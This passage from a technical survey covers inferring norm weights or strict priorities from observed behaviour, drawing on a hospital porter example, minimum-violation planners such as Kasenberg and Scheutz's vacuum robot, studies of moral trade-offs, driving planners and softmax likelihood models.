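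Discounting can again make weights and strict priorities lead to different choices. With γ at 0.99, a weight of 200 on norm A outweighs even a permanent violation of norm B, which totals 100, if both violations start now. But a step in the quiet zone 528 steps from now counts for only 200 × 0.99⁵²⁸, or about 0.99, which is less than one step on the wrong side today. A porter with that weight would therefore enter the quiet zone later to avoid a wrong-side step now, whereas a porter with strict priorities would take the wrong-side step.

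Kasenberg and Scheutz first describe a lexicographic ordering of norms, in which weights matter only among norms of equal rank, but they implement a single weighted sum and leave the ordering to future work. Their weights of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 approximate such an ordering but don't fully enforce it. An injury to a human that is certain to happen adds 40,000 to the sum, more than the 20,600 for violating the other three norms forever. But one step of damage to the robot adds 200, less than the 500 for interrupting people forever.

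### The compromise that no weights can explain

Suppose the porter has three routes. The first takes ten steps on the wrong side, with vector (0, 10), the second takes ten steps in the quiet zone, (10, 0), and the third takes six steps of each kind, (6, 6). Their weighted violations are $10w_B$, $10w_A$ and $6(w_A + w_B)$. The smaller of the first two is at most their average, $5(w_A + w_B)$, which is less than $6(w_A + w_B)$ for any positive weights, so the third route is never the best.

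Strict priority cannot make the compromise the best route either, because under each ranking the best route is one of the extremes. A partial order that leaves A and B unranked permits the compromise, but it also permits every other route.

No choice of weights makes (6, 6) the best route, but other compromises can be best. If the third route had the vector (4, 4), it would be the best one for any ratio $w_A/w_B$ between 2/3 and 3/2. On a graph of the vectors, the straight line joining the two extremes passes between these points, with (4, 4) on the same side as the origin and (6, 6) on the far side. The analyst should check which side of the line a compromise is on before concluding anything from it.

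A porter who chooses (6, 6) may feel that each further violation of the same norm is worse than the one before. If the penalty for each norm grows with the square of the count, the three routes total 100, 72 and 100 at equal weights, and the compromise has the lowest total. The analyst can represent this by squaring the counts and keeping the weighted sum. So when a weighted sum of the raw counts fails to explain a choice, the problem may be how violations are measured rather than how different norms are compared.

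It also matters whether the porter judges each trip separately. A porter who takes the compromise two days in a row has total violations of (12, 12). One who takes a different extreme each day has (10, 10), which is better on both norms. Someone who cares about the total should therefore alternate, and over a long record alternation looks much like the random choices of someone who doesn't care. The order of the trips can help tell them apart.

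If a porter prefers (6, 6), an analyst who fits a weighted sum can explain those trips only as mistakes. Under the usual error models, a mistake is never more likely than the best option, so a compromise that occurs more often than either extreme is evidence against the weighted sum.

### What strict priority means when outcomes are uncertain

When chance affects the outcome, the demonstrator has to compare expected violations. Suppose one route takes 60 steps on the wrong side and never goes near the quiet zone. Another takes one wrong-side step but carries a one-in-a-million chance that a passing bed will push the trolley into the quiet zone for one step. A porter with $w = 1{,}000$ chooses the second route, because its expected weighted violations total 1.001, compared with 60 for the first. A porter who ranks A strictly above B chooses the first route, however many wrong-side steps it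 takes, because any extra risk of violating A outweighs any reduction in violations of B.

If someone else will clear up the broken glass after one step, the weighted robot leaves it whenever the chance of an injury is below about 0.5 percent. A robot with strict priorities would vacuum it up at any chance above zero.

The analyst can also use risk to estimate large weights from short detours. A porter who accepts a chance $p$ of one step in the quiet zone to save $\Delta$ wrong-side steps reveals that $w$ is at most $\Delta/p$, and one who refuses reveals that it is at least $\Delta/p$. Refusing a one-in-a-thousand chance to save five steps implies a weight of 5,000 or more, even in a corridor where no detour takes more than six steps. But the porter may not know the chance is one in a thousand, and may never have thought about it.

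Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out which principles of rational choice a strict ranking gives up. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which concern preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
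- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

A person who satisfies all four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single number. In 1954 Hausner showed that without Continuity, the single number becomes a list of numbers, which the person compares lexicographically. Continuity implies that, for the porter, some chance of a step in the quiet zone is exactly as bad as one certain step on the wrong side. That chance is $1/w$ for a porter who gives a quiet-zone step $w$ times the weight of a wrong-side step, but no such chance exists for a porter who ranks the norms strictly.

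Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom they call Safety First, which singles out one unsafe outcome $o^\dagger$. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q,$$

so that any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. The person first compares the probability of staying safe, and only if that is equal compares the expected utility of what happens when things stay safe.

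The paper extends the theory to decisions made step by step, assuming that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Each step in the resulting lexicographic MDP yields a list of rewards. If the discount factors are below one, some policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomize is best from every starting point, as in an ordinary MDP. This guarantee fails for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximizes one quantity while keeping others within limits, because the best policy may have to randomize. An analyst who assumes a strict ranking can therefore treat variation in the porter's choices as ties or mistakes, but a porter who has to stay within a limit might vary them on purpose.

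In the two-number version, nothing that happens after an unsafe event affects the score. A porter who had set one foot in the quiet zone would no longer care how long they stayed there, or which side of the corridor they used afterwards. This suits a norm that is either kept or broken, but ranking the number of steps in the quiet zone above everything else requires the paper's more general version. Shakerinava and colleagues also say that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

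A harder objection comes from Huemer (2010), who argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with such priorities risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical. All three can happen to the porter. If only violations that are certain to happen count, the priority of the quiet zone hardly ever applies. If every chance of a violation counts, almost any route carries some tiny risk of entering the zone, so the porter spends the whole trip reducing that risk and never considers norm B. If only chances above one percent count, two trips with a risk of 0.7 percent each are acceptable separately but not together, because their combined risk is about 1.4 percent.

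Strict priority can be tested against behavior. In a realistic model, two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk of violating the top norm, so under strict priority, lower norms should have almost no influence on behavior. If the porter visibly cares about a lower norm, such as keeping right, either the ranking is wrong or the porter treats small risks as zero. Some solvers for ranked objectives allow this kind of slack, but with a human demonstrator, the analyst must also infer how much slack there is.

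### Whether people weigh or rank

The most direct evidence comes from *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022). The study asked 1,745 American adults how a country certain to win a war should end it. In the introductory version, conventional fighting kills 6 million conscripted soldiers, while bombing that kills 4 million civilians ends the war at once and saves almost all the soldiers. Less bombing is also possible, and saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Each participant judged 21 scenarios in each of two framings, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved per civilian killed. Fifteen of the 21 scenarios offered intermediate options.

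Someone with a strict ranking should choose the same extreme every time. Someone with fixed weights should also choose extremes, but switch from one to the other when the number of soldiers saved per civilian passes a threshold. The options in each scenario lie roughly on a straight line, so an intermediate option can at best tie with the extremes.

In fact, 71 percent of the participants chose a compromise in at least one framing, and these choices do not look like mistakes. Of those who compromised in a given framing, 85 percent did so three times or more, with an average of 8.8. Their answers were also consistent. Guzmán and colleagues checked them against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which a person violates when their choices imply in some scenarios that one outcome is better than another and in others that it is worse. The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 violations.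 Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations, while people who compromised had a median of zero.

These results count against strict ranking and plain weighted sums alike. Guzmán and colleagues fitted the average answers with a curved function instead. One of its parameters came out very close to 2, and at exactly 2 the function is

$$v = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)\, s},$$

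where $c$ and $s$ are the numbers of civilians and soldiers spared and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. In the framing where neither group wanted the war, $\alpha$ was 0.61. In the introductory version, this function is highest when about 2.0 million civilians and 2.9 million soldiers survive. A weighted sum with the same $\alpha$ would spare all 4 million civilians and no soldiers. The curve gives each further death in a group more importance than the last, as with the porter whose costs grow with the square of the steps. As evidence about individuals, though, the curve is weak, because the average of people who disagree can look like a compromise even if nobody makes one. The counts of individual compromises are better evidence.

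The weight also varied with the story. It was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. An analyst who infers a weight in one context should be cautious about using it in another.

Another 367 participants gave the same extreme answer in every scenario and both framings. They seem to have strict rankings, but the range of scenarios was too narrow to confirm this. No scenario saved more than seven soldiers per civilian, so someone who valued one civilian's life as much as eight soldiers' lives would also always spare the civilians.

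The study targeted Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming innocent people competes with deliberate reasoning about consequences. Greene and Cushman had suggested that the alarm acts as an absolute prohibition, which people cannot weigh against other values. Greene replied to the study that the theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that this misses their main point, because no version of the theory explains why the compromises are consistent with one another. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) accepts that the theory needs revision, but maintains that studies of people with brain lesions still support separate emotional and rational processes. An analyst inferring norm weights can mostly ignore this dispute, because the inference depends on which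 options people choose, and the two sides now disagree less about that than they did.

Evidence for ranking comes mainly from research on protected or sacred values. *Omission and Compromise* defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which prohibits comparisons and trade-offs. This definition combines two of the models above. Someone who treats a value as infinite gives it strict priority, and should choose quickly and always the same way. If they instead refuse to compare it with other values, they have a partial order and could choose either way.

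*The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) reports brain-imaging evidence that people process sacred values as rules, without calculating costs and benefits. Other studies scanned people who said they would fight and die for such values, and found less activity in brain regions associated with deliberation. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that two of the most direct studies chose participants for their extreme ideologies.

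People may hold protected values less firmly than they say. Questionnaires ask, for example, whether integrity is a value "that one should not sacrifice, no matter the benefits", and respondents lose nothing by agreeing. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* used this item alongside a bribery game. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people who held such values to think of counterexamples, which had some effect on their answers. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes that some protected values are exaggerated moral rules, held by people who haven't imagined a case in which ignoring the rule would be acceptable.

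In much of this research, a moral value conflicts with money or some other material gain, whereas in a norm conflict, one norm conflicts with another. A person could refuse every bribe and still weigh honesty against kindness. The model with levels can represent such a person by placing the norms together on one level and convenience on a level below. This model would be a reasonable first guess for the porter if the records include some trips on which breaking a norm would only have saved time.

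The war dilemma has the opposite weakness, because it shows participants the exact consequences of every option. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* points out that real situations have no such explicit trade-off between soldiers and civilians, and that it is uncertain how far people make trade-offs when none is spelled out. Nobody tells the porter that one step in the quiet zone will save four steps on the wrong side. The porter may keep out of the zone until the detour becomes absurdly long, and we could detect this only in records that include some detours of that length.

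## Computing what a minimum-violation agent would do

To test a candidate pair of weights against the porter's twenty trips, the analyst has to know which route is best under those weights. With two routes, one comparison is enough. A hospital with hundreds of corridors, people walking about and a dozen norms has too many possible routes to list, so the analyst needs a planner to find the best one. A search for the best-fitting weights may call the planner thousands of times, and any error in the planner's routes distorts the inferred weights.

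Most of the computation doesn't depend on the weights. The norms and the world model determine a graph of possible behavior, and the weights only set the penalties on its edges. The analyst can therefore build the graph once and change the penalties for each new candidate set of weights.

### When each action has one result

In a deterministic world, the planner looks for the cheapest path through this graph. The procedure of Reyes Castro and colleagues has four steps:

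1. Turn each norm into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that reads a path's labels one step at a time and ends in an accepting state if the path obeys the norm.
2. Add transitions that skip a step at a price. The automaton ignores the step and stays where it is, and the agent pays the norm's weight times the duration of the step.
3. Form the product of the automata and the world model. Each product state records where the agent is and which state every automaton is in.
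4. Find the cheapest path from the start to a product state in which the task is complete and every automaton accepts.

The norm G (quiet → F report) shows why the product is necessary. Its automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "report owed", so the product contains two copies of the hospital's floor plan. A porter who enters the quiet zone moves to the "report owed" copy and can return only by making a report. Alternatively, the porter can accept a penalty for skipping the step in the quiet zone and stay in the first copy. The planner picks the path with the lowest total weight, so it chooses the route and which violations to accept at the same time.

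Under strict priority, each edge has a list of penalties, one for each priority level, and the search compares the totals lexicographically. This works because the penalties add up along a path. The robustness measures of signal temporal logic don't, so planners that use them need a different kind of search.

As printed, the definition in Reyes Castro and colleagues lets a penalized transition lead to any state of the automaton, not just the current one, which can cause trouble. Suppose the automaton for keeping right has a "broken" state. The porter could enter that state on the first wrong-side step, continue on the wrong side without penalty, and incur a penalty only for a single step at the end to get out. This can't happen with the paper's own traffic rules, because their automata have only one state each, but an analyst using other norms should make sure that a penalized transition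 leaves the automaton in its current state.

Tůmová and colleagues give a bound on the running time of a related construction, which rewards each formula that a path satisfies as a whole and has no skips. Their search takes time

$$O(|P| \log |P|), \qquad |P| \in O\big(|T| \cdot 2^{O(|\Phi|)}\big),$$

where $|P|$ is the size of the product, $|T|$ the size of the world model and $|\Phi|$ the total number of operators in the formulas. The obvious alternative is to take every subset of the $n$ norms and ask a model checker, a program that tests paths against formulas, whether some path satisfies that subset. This can take up to $2^n$ separate runs, or 1,024 for ten norms.

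The saving is smaller than the number of runs suggests, because most of the subsets contain fewer norms and need smaller automata. By the paper's worst-case formulas, ten norms with two operators each lead to an automaton with 22 million states, while the automata for all the separate runs have 156 million states in total, about seven times as many. This advantage can disappear, because the automaton for a prohibition such as G ¬quiet gets stuck when the path breaks the norm, and fixing this can double the size of the combined automaton for each such norm.

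For a car, whose position is continuous, Reyes Castro and colleagues sample positions at random, connect nearby ones with drivable curves, and extend the product with each sample. Each new sample takes time $O(m^2 \log n)$, where $m$ is the number of automaton states and $n$ the number of samples. The best route found approaches the true optimum as the samples accumulate, but it can be far off at first. In one simulation, the best route after 60 seconds had a violation of 28.3 on the lowest of three priority levels and none on the others. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route with a violation of only 1.6. An analyst who stopped the planner at 60 seconds would be comparing drivers with a route that wasn't optimal, and could detect the error if a driver violated the norms less than the supposed minimum.

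### When outcomes depend on chance

In an MDP, the planner has to find a policy with the lowest expected violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz do this in six steps:

1. Convert each norm into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which reads an endless sequence of labels. The automaton comes with pairs of state sets, Fin and Inf. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and some state in Inf infinitely often.
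2. Add the keep-or-suspend choice for each norm at every step. When the agent suspends a norm, its automaton stays where it is and the agent pays the norm's weight.
3. Build the product MDP, whose states combine a state of the world with a state of every automaton, and whose actions combine an ordinary action with a keep-or-suspend choice for every norm.
4. Find the accepting end components. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. It is accepting if an agent that keeps visiting all its states satisfies the automata.
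5. Compute the lowest expected violation cost from every product state by value iteration, first inside the accepting components and then everywhere else.
6. While acting, revise the earlier keep-or-suspend choices in the light of what has happened since.

Value iteration starts from a guess about the cost $V(x)$ of each product state $x$ and repeatedly applies

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min_{a,\,z} \Big[ \sum_{i \,:\, z_i = \text{suspend}} w_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{x'} T^{\otimes}(x, (a,z), x')\, V(x') \Big],$$

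where $a$ is the ordinary action, $z$ the list of keep-or-suspend choices and $T^{\otimes}$ the transition function of the product. States outside the accepting components start at the highest possible cost, $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, which for the vacuum-cleaning robot's four norms is 4,020,600. If the agent can't reach any accepting component from a state, the planner never updates that state's cost, so the agent avoids it.

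The method uses end components because violation costs alone don't penalize endless delay. A porter who owes a report and keeps putting it off never suspends the norm, so value iteration assigns the delay no cost. But a run that stays in "report owed" forever is not accepting. The same problem can arise inside an accepting component, because a policy that minimizes violation cost there may never make the report. To fix this, Kasenberg and Scheutz keep only the actions that minimize violation cost, look for end components again among those, and have the agent take each remaining action with some probability. This was enough in every domain they tried.

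The planner returns a set of equally good actions, and another algorithm may choose among them to pursue other goals.

### Revising earlier suspensions

Suppose the porter goes through the quiet zone intending to report it, and then the reporting desk closes for good. If the norm stayed in force for that step, the obligation to report could never be met. The planner instead retroactively marks the norm as suspended for the quiet-zone step, which adds one unit of violation and leaves no outstanding obligation. It can do this because a suspension is only a bookkeeping entry and has no effect on the world.

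To make such revisions, the planner keeps a list of all product states that fit the agent's history. For each one it stores $C_t(x)$, the lowest past cost of keep-or-suspend choices that would have led there by time $t$. It then takes the current state to be the one with the lowest

$$C_t(x) + \gamma^{t+1} V(x),$$

and leaves out any state from which no accepting component is reachable.

The values $V(x)$ don't account for these revisions, because in the product MDP the agent chooses whether to keep or suspend a norm before the outcome is known. This affects risky choices, such as the one in the broken-glass scenario. Read literally, the procedure makes the robot either suspend the injury norm in advance, incurring the full penalty of 40,000, or keep it and risk a state it can't recover from. But Kasenberg and Scheutz's figure of 5,001 includes that penalty multiplied by the one-in-eight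 chance of an injury, as if the robot suspended the norm only after an injury had occurred.

An analyst who wants violations to count in proportion to their probability should let the planner choose after the outcome. This puts the choice of $z$ inside the sum:

$$V(s,q) \leftarrow \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \, \min_z \Big[ \sum_{i \,:\, z_i = \text{suspend}} w_i \;+\; \gamma\, V(s', q'_z) \Big].$$

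Here $s$ is the state of the world, $q$ lists the automaton states, and $q'_z$ lists them after the automata have read the labels of $s'$ under the choices $z$. Without this change, the planner overestimates the penalty for taking risks, and the analyst will infer weights that are too low for norms that people risk breaking. For a one-in-eight risk, the weight could be too low by a factor of eight.

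### How the problem grows with the number of norms

A product state records the state of every automaton, so each added norm multiplies the number of product states. With ten norms that each have a two-state automaton, the product is 1,024 times as large as the world model. The number of actions also grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, because each action includes a choice to keep or suspend each norm. The planner therefore has about a million times as many state-action pairs to evaluate as it would without norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that their method quickly becomes intractable for norm sets of moderate size, and they suggest heuristics for selecting the norms that are likely to matter.

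The growth is much slower for simple prohibitions. The automaton for G ¬quiet has one state in which the norm is intact and one in which it is permanently violated. Suspending the norm outside the quiet zone adds a penalty with no benefit, while keeping it in force inside the zone leads to the permanently violated state. A planner that chooses after seeing the outcome therefore has only one sensible option in each state, and the analyst can simply assign a penalty to every state in the quiet zone. The porter's two norms don't enlarge the product at all. An analyst can save a great deal of computing by treating such norms as penalties and building automata only for norms that require memory, such as the duty to report.

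### The vacuum-cleaning robot, forwards and backwards

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner in four simulated scenarios. They gave it weights of 1 for clean rooms, 5 for interruptions, 200 for damage and 40,000 for injury. Each scenario has two rooms and a human who moves to the other room with probability 0.125 at each step. Except in the last scenario, the human also makes a harmless mess with probability 0.2 per step.

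In the first scenario, the robot's only norm is to keep the rooms clean. It vacuums for as long as its battery allows, recharges, and starts again, because an empty battery would leave the rooms dirty forever. This shows that the planner can choose a short violation to avoid a permanent one, but with a single norm there are no relative weights to infer.

The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms. For each choice, the last column of the table gives the values of one weight for which the paper's comparison would still favor that choice, with the other weights held at their set values.

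| Scenario | What the robot does | Cost of its choice against the alternative | The choice stays the same if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | Waits | 2.97 against 200 | the damage weight is above 2.97 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the human | Vacuums | 200 against at least 5,001 | the injury weight is above 1,592 |
| Broken glass, with a human who may be on the phone | Warns the human and leaves the glass | 103.96 against 200 | the damage weight is above 103.96 |

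The 1,592 comes from solving $1 + 0.125\,w = 200$. An observer who saw all three choices could not distinguish the true weights of 200 and 40,000 from weights of 150 and 2,000. The phone scenario is the most informative about damage, because it sets the damage weight against a permanently dirty room. It shows that

$$w_{\text{damage}} > 100\, w_{\text{clean}} + 0.792\, w_{\text{interrupt}}.$$

These thresholds follow from the comparisons printed in the paper, which leave out some of the robot's options. The puddle, for example, starts with three units of dirt, and vacuuming and evaporation each remove one unit per step. If the puddle keeps evaporating while the robot vacuums, one step of vacuuming means the floor is dirty for one step less, so waiting is best whenever the damage weight is above about 1. If evaporation pauses while the robot vacuums, vacuuming saves no time, so waiting is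 best at any positive weight and the choice gives no information about the weight's size. The paper's description fits either reading.

The error is much larger for the broken glass, where the one-step comparison overstates the bound by a factor of about fifty. The figure of 5,001 covers one step, but the glass stays on the floor until the robot removes it. The human keeps moving between the rooms, and with γ at 0.99 the expected number of injuries adds up to about 6.5. The penalty for never removing the glass is therefore at least 6.5 times the injury weight, which is more than 200 once that weight exceeds about 31. Above that weight, delaying the removal doesn't help either.

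Kasenberg and Scheutz chose weights that make protecting the human far more important than protecting the robot, and they explain the robot's vacuuming by that difference. But a robot with an injury weight of 40 and a damage weight of 200 would also vacuum, because it would be weighing one step of damage to itself against a long series of injuries, so the behavior doesn't establish that priority. An analyst should therefore run the planner again for each candidate weight instead of working out bounds from a single step.

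### Planners from 2026

The product MDP suits small worlds with discrete states. Analyzing records of real driving requires planners that handle continuous motion, and several from 2026 are fast enough for an inverse method to call repeatedly. Their designers built them to control cars, so an analyst has to check what using each one would imply about a human driver.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* turns a strict ranking into a single number. It first sorts each rule's violation into a few bands and then gives each rule its own block of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In its overtaking example, collisions get one digit, progress gets three and lane-keeping gets two, so the total is

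$$32\, c_{\text{collision}} + 4\, c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}.$$

Passing the broken-down vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5. Staying in the lane with little progress scores 20, and a trajectory that collides scores 48. The method is a version of using very large weights to imitate a strict ranking, and it works because the bands cap each violation. To find a good trajectory, the planner samples many sequences of steering and acceleration, shifts toward the better ones, and gradually narrows the search.

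The paper tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The planner took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the usual method, which optimizes one rule at a time and holds the earlier results fixed. The usual method also found no feasible solution in 51.3 percent of the scenarios, because it had to discard every sample that fell short on a higher-priority rule. Where both methods found a solution, the solutions were almost equally good.

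At 0.38 seconds per plan, testing 1,000 candidate rankings on all 1,750 scenarios would take about 185 hours. The planner also doesn't always find the optimal plan. On a simple problem with a known optimum, the cost of its plans was 0.26 percent too high on average. On the traffic scenarios, the strongest of five rival solvers found a better trajectory about a quarter of the time.

The bands can also reverse a preference. In the overtaking example, one trajectory makes slightly more progress than another but strays further from its lane. Under a strict ranking, the first trajectory is better because progress ranks above lane-keeping. But both trajectories fall into the same band for progress, so lane-keeping decides and the planner chooses the second. An analyst who uses overly wide bands could mistake a driver who cares about small differences in progress for one who is careless about lanes.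 Narrower bands reduce the problem, and in the paper the excess violation fell steadily as the number of bands grew.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) takes a faster but looser approach. Its controller plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first tenth of a second, and plans again. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. At each step, every tier has one slack variable, which measures how far the car may exceed the limits in that tier. The controller penalizes the squares of the slacks with weights of $10^8$, $10^5$, $10^2$ and 1.

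The median planning time was 28 milliseconds. Without a time limit, the slowest plan took 5.74 seconds. With a limit of 90 milliseconds, the slowest took 104 milliseconds because the solver checks the limit only between iterations, and 11.9 percent of the plans reached the limit and returned the best attempt so far. In 150 scenarios from Waymo's driving data, the controller complied with safety and regulatory rules 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the recorded human drivers and 91.8 and 91.5 percent for two other planners. When Hajieghrary and colleagues gave all four tiers the same weight, the gap to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Setting all the weights to $10^8$ widened it to 1.03 points, so the improvement came from the ordering of the tiers.

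The paper describes this as a priority bias that doesn't guarantee a lexicographic order. Because the slacks are squared, a regulatory slack of 1 has a penalty of $10^5$, the same as a safety slack of about 0.03, so the controller will allow a small safety violation to avoid a large regulatory one.

Two features of this controller would undermine an inference about human drivers. The rules in a tier share one slack variable, set by whichever rule needs the most slack, so breaking a second rule in the same tier can add nothing to the penalty. An analyst would need a separate slack for each rule to infer separate weights. The controller also uses the recorded human trajectory as a weak guide and as the center of its permitted route. Its predictions would therefore resemble the human's driving partly because the trajectory was an input, which would make poor weights look better than they are.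 An analyst should replace the recorded trajectory with a route taken from the map.

Both planners look only three seconds ahead, so a driver who crosses a line early to prepare for an obstacle ten seconds away would seem to be breaking a rule for no reason. If many drivers violate norms well before the conflict that explains the violation, the analyst should lengthen the planning horizon before changing the weights.

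In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) train a policy instead of planning each trip separately. The policy imitates an expert subject to constraints that may be impossible to satisfy together. An augmented Lagrangian method solves such a problem in rounds, penalizing violations and adjusting the penalty after each round. Andrews and colleagues use one penalty for higher-priority constraints and another for lower-priority ones, and shrink the ratio of the lower-priority penalty to the higher-priority one toward zero. They prove that if the problem is convex and the higher-priority constraints can all be satisfied together, the result satisfies them exactly, then violates the lower-priority ones as little as possible, and only then imitates the expert as closely as it can.

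This method was tested on a simulated car that has to brake for a pedestrian without exceeding a limit on acceleration. The expert hit the pedestrian in 18 percent of trials. A policy that gave both constraints the same priority did so in 14 percent, and one that ignored the pedestrian constraint did so in 31 percent. The policy that put the pedestrian first had no collisions in 2,000 trials. That policy was a neural network, which the convex theory doesn't cover, so the result is encouraging but carries no guarantee.

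The paper reports no running times, but training took 15 rounds of 5,000 optimization steps, and an inverse method would have to repeat that training for every candidate ranking. The imitation term also has the same problem as the recorded path, because the policy learns from the behavior it is supposed to predict. For inference, the analyst could replace that term with travel time.

For small problems, value iteration has the advantage of giving the expected cost of every action in every state, including the ones the demonstrator should have avoided. The two car planners return only their best trajectory, and the trained policy returns only an action. With these methods, an analyst who wants to know how bad a suboptimal trip was has to generate the alternatives separately and calculate the violations of each.

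## Turning the planning model into a likelihood

A planner can calculate the weighted violation of each route the porter might take. To compare candidate weights, the analyst also needs the probability that a porter with those weights would have made the twenty recorded trips. This probability, as a function of the weights, is the likelihood. Calculating it requires a model of error, and the analyst can infer different weights from the same trips depending on which error model they use.

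### Why a perfect minimizer won't do

A porter who never errs takes the best route with probability 1 and any other route with probability 0. The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so a single suboptimal choice makes it zero. Let norm B have weight 1 and norm A weight $w$. Four of the twenty trips have probability zero if $w$ is between 3 and 6, and ten do if it is outside that range. Every candidate value of $w$ therefore has a likelihood of zero, so the analyst has no reason to prefer one to another.

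Ties cause a different problem. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner returns the set of best actions but doesn't specify how often the agent takes each. Suppose the analyst splits ties evenly and allows weights of zero, as Kasenberg does. If both weights are zero, all routes tie and the record has probability $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. Every other pair of weights gives the record a probability of zero, so the analyst would have to conclude that the porter cares about neither norm. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) make the general point in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal.

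### A constant error rate

The simplest fix is to assume that the porter takes the worse route with a fixed probability ε. For any $w$ between 3 and 6, the record then has sixteen correct choices and four errors, and its likelihood is $(1-\varepsilon)^{16}\varepsilon^{4}$. This is largest at ε = 0.2, where its logarithm is −10.01. For $w$ outside that range, there are ten errors, and the log-likelihood can't exceed −13.86. The record therefore supports ratios between 3 and 6, but the likelihood is the same for every ratio in that range.

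A constant error rate treats errors as lapses of attention, equally likely whatever the stakes. A porter with ε = 0.2 would take a detour of sixty wrong-side steps one time in five. That might fit someone who takes wrong turnings, but not someone who misjudges which of two similar routes is better. The rate's effect also depends on whether it applies to each trip or each step. A 2 percent chance of error at each step leaves only a 36 percent chance of completing fifty steps without one.

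Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner can use a policy of this form, called epsilon-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε. The randomness is meant to keep the agent visiting the states that its norms require, so their ε does not estimate how often people err.

### A softmax over whole trips

A more common repair makes bad errors rarer than small ones. The probability of a trip $\tau$ is

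$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\beta \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\Big(-\beta \sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau')\Big).$$

The sum $Z$, called the partition function, runs over every trip the porter could have made and ensures that the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the porter is. With two routes, $Z = e^{-\beta w} + e^{-\beta d}$, and dividing $e^{-\beta d}$ by $Z$ gives

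$$P(\text{avoid quiet zone}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w-d)}}.$$

With $w = 5$ and β = 1, the porter avoids the quiet zone with probability 0.881 when the detour takes three steps and 0.269 when it takes six. The log-likelihood of the record is

$$8\ln 0.881 + 2\ln 0.119 + 2\ln 0.269 + 8\ln 0.731 = -10.40.$$

The values $w = 4.5$ and β = 0.924 reproduce the observed splits exactly and give a log-likelihood of −10.01, the same as the best constant error rate. Both error models therefore fit the twenty trips equally well, but trips with other detour lengths could distinguish them. The table gives the probability of avoiding the quiet zone under each model, with $w = 4.5$ in both.

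| Wrong-side steps | Constant error rate, ε = 0.2 | Softmax, β = 0.924 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.001 |

There are two usual arguments for the exponential form. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's axiom of choice from mathematical psychology, under which people choose each option in proportion to its desirability. The softmax adds the assumption that desirability is an exponential function of reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the other argument, which is based on maximum entropy. The softmax is the most spread-out probability distribution over trips that has the same average violations as the record, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

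The softmax also changes which trips are informative. If the porter is a perfect minimizer, an analyst learns nothing about the weights from days with a fully lawful route. Under the softmax, careless violations on those days count as evidence. With $w = 5$ and β = 1, a porter choosing between a lawful route and one with a single wrong-side step picks the second 27 percent of the time. If the second route instead has a single step in the quiet zone, the porter picks it 0.7 percent of the time. An analyst could estimate $w$ from these violations alone, but only if the porter's carelessness decreases with a norm's importance exactly as the formula specifies.

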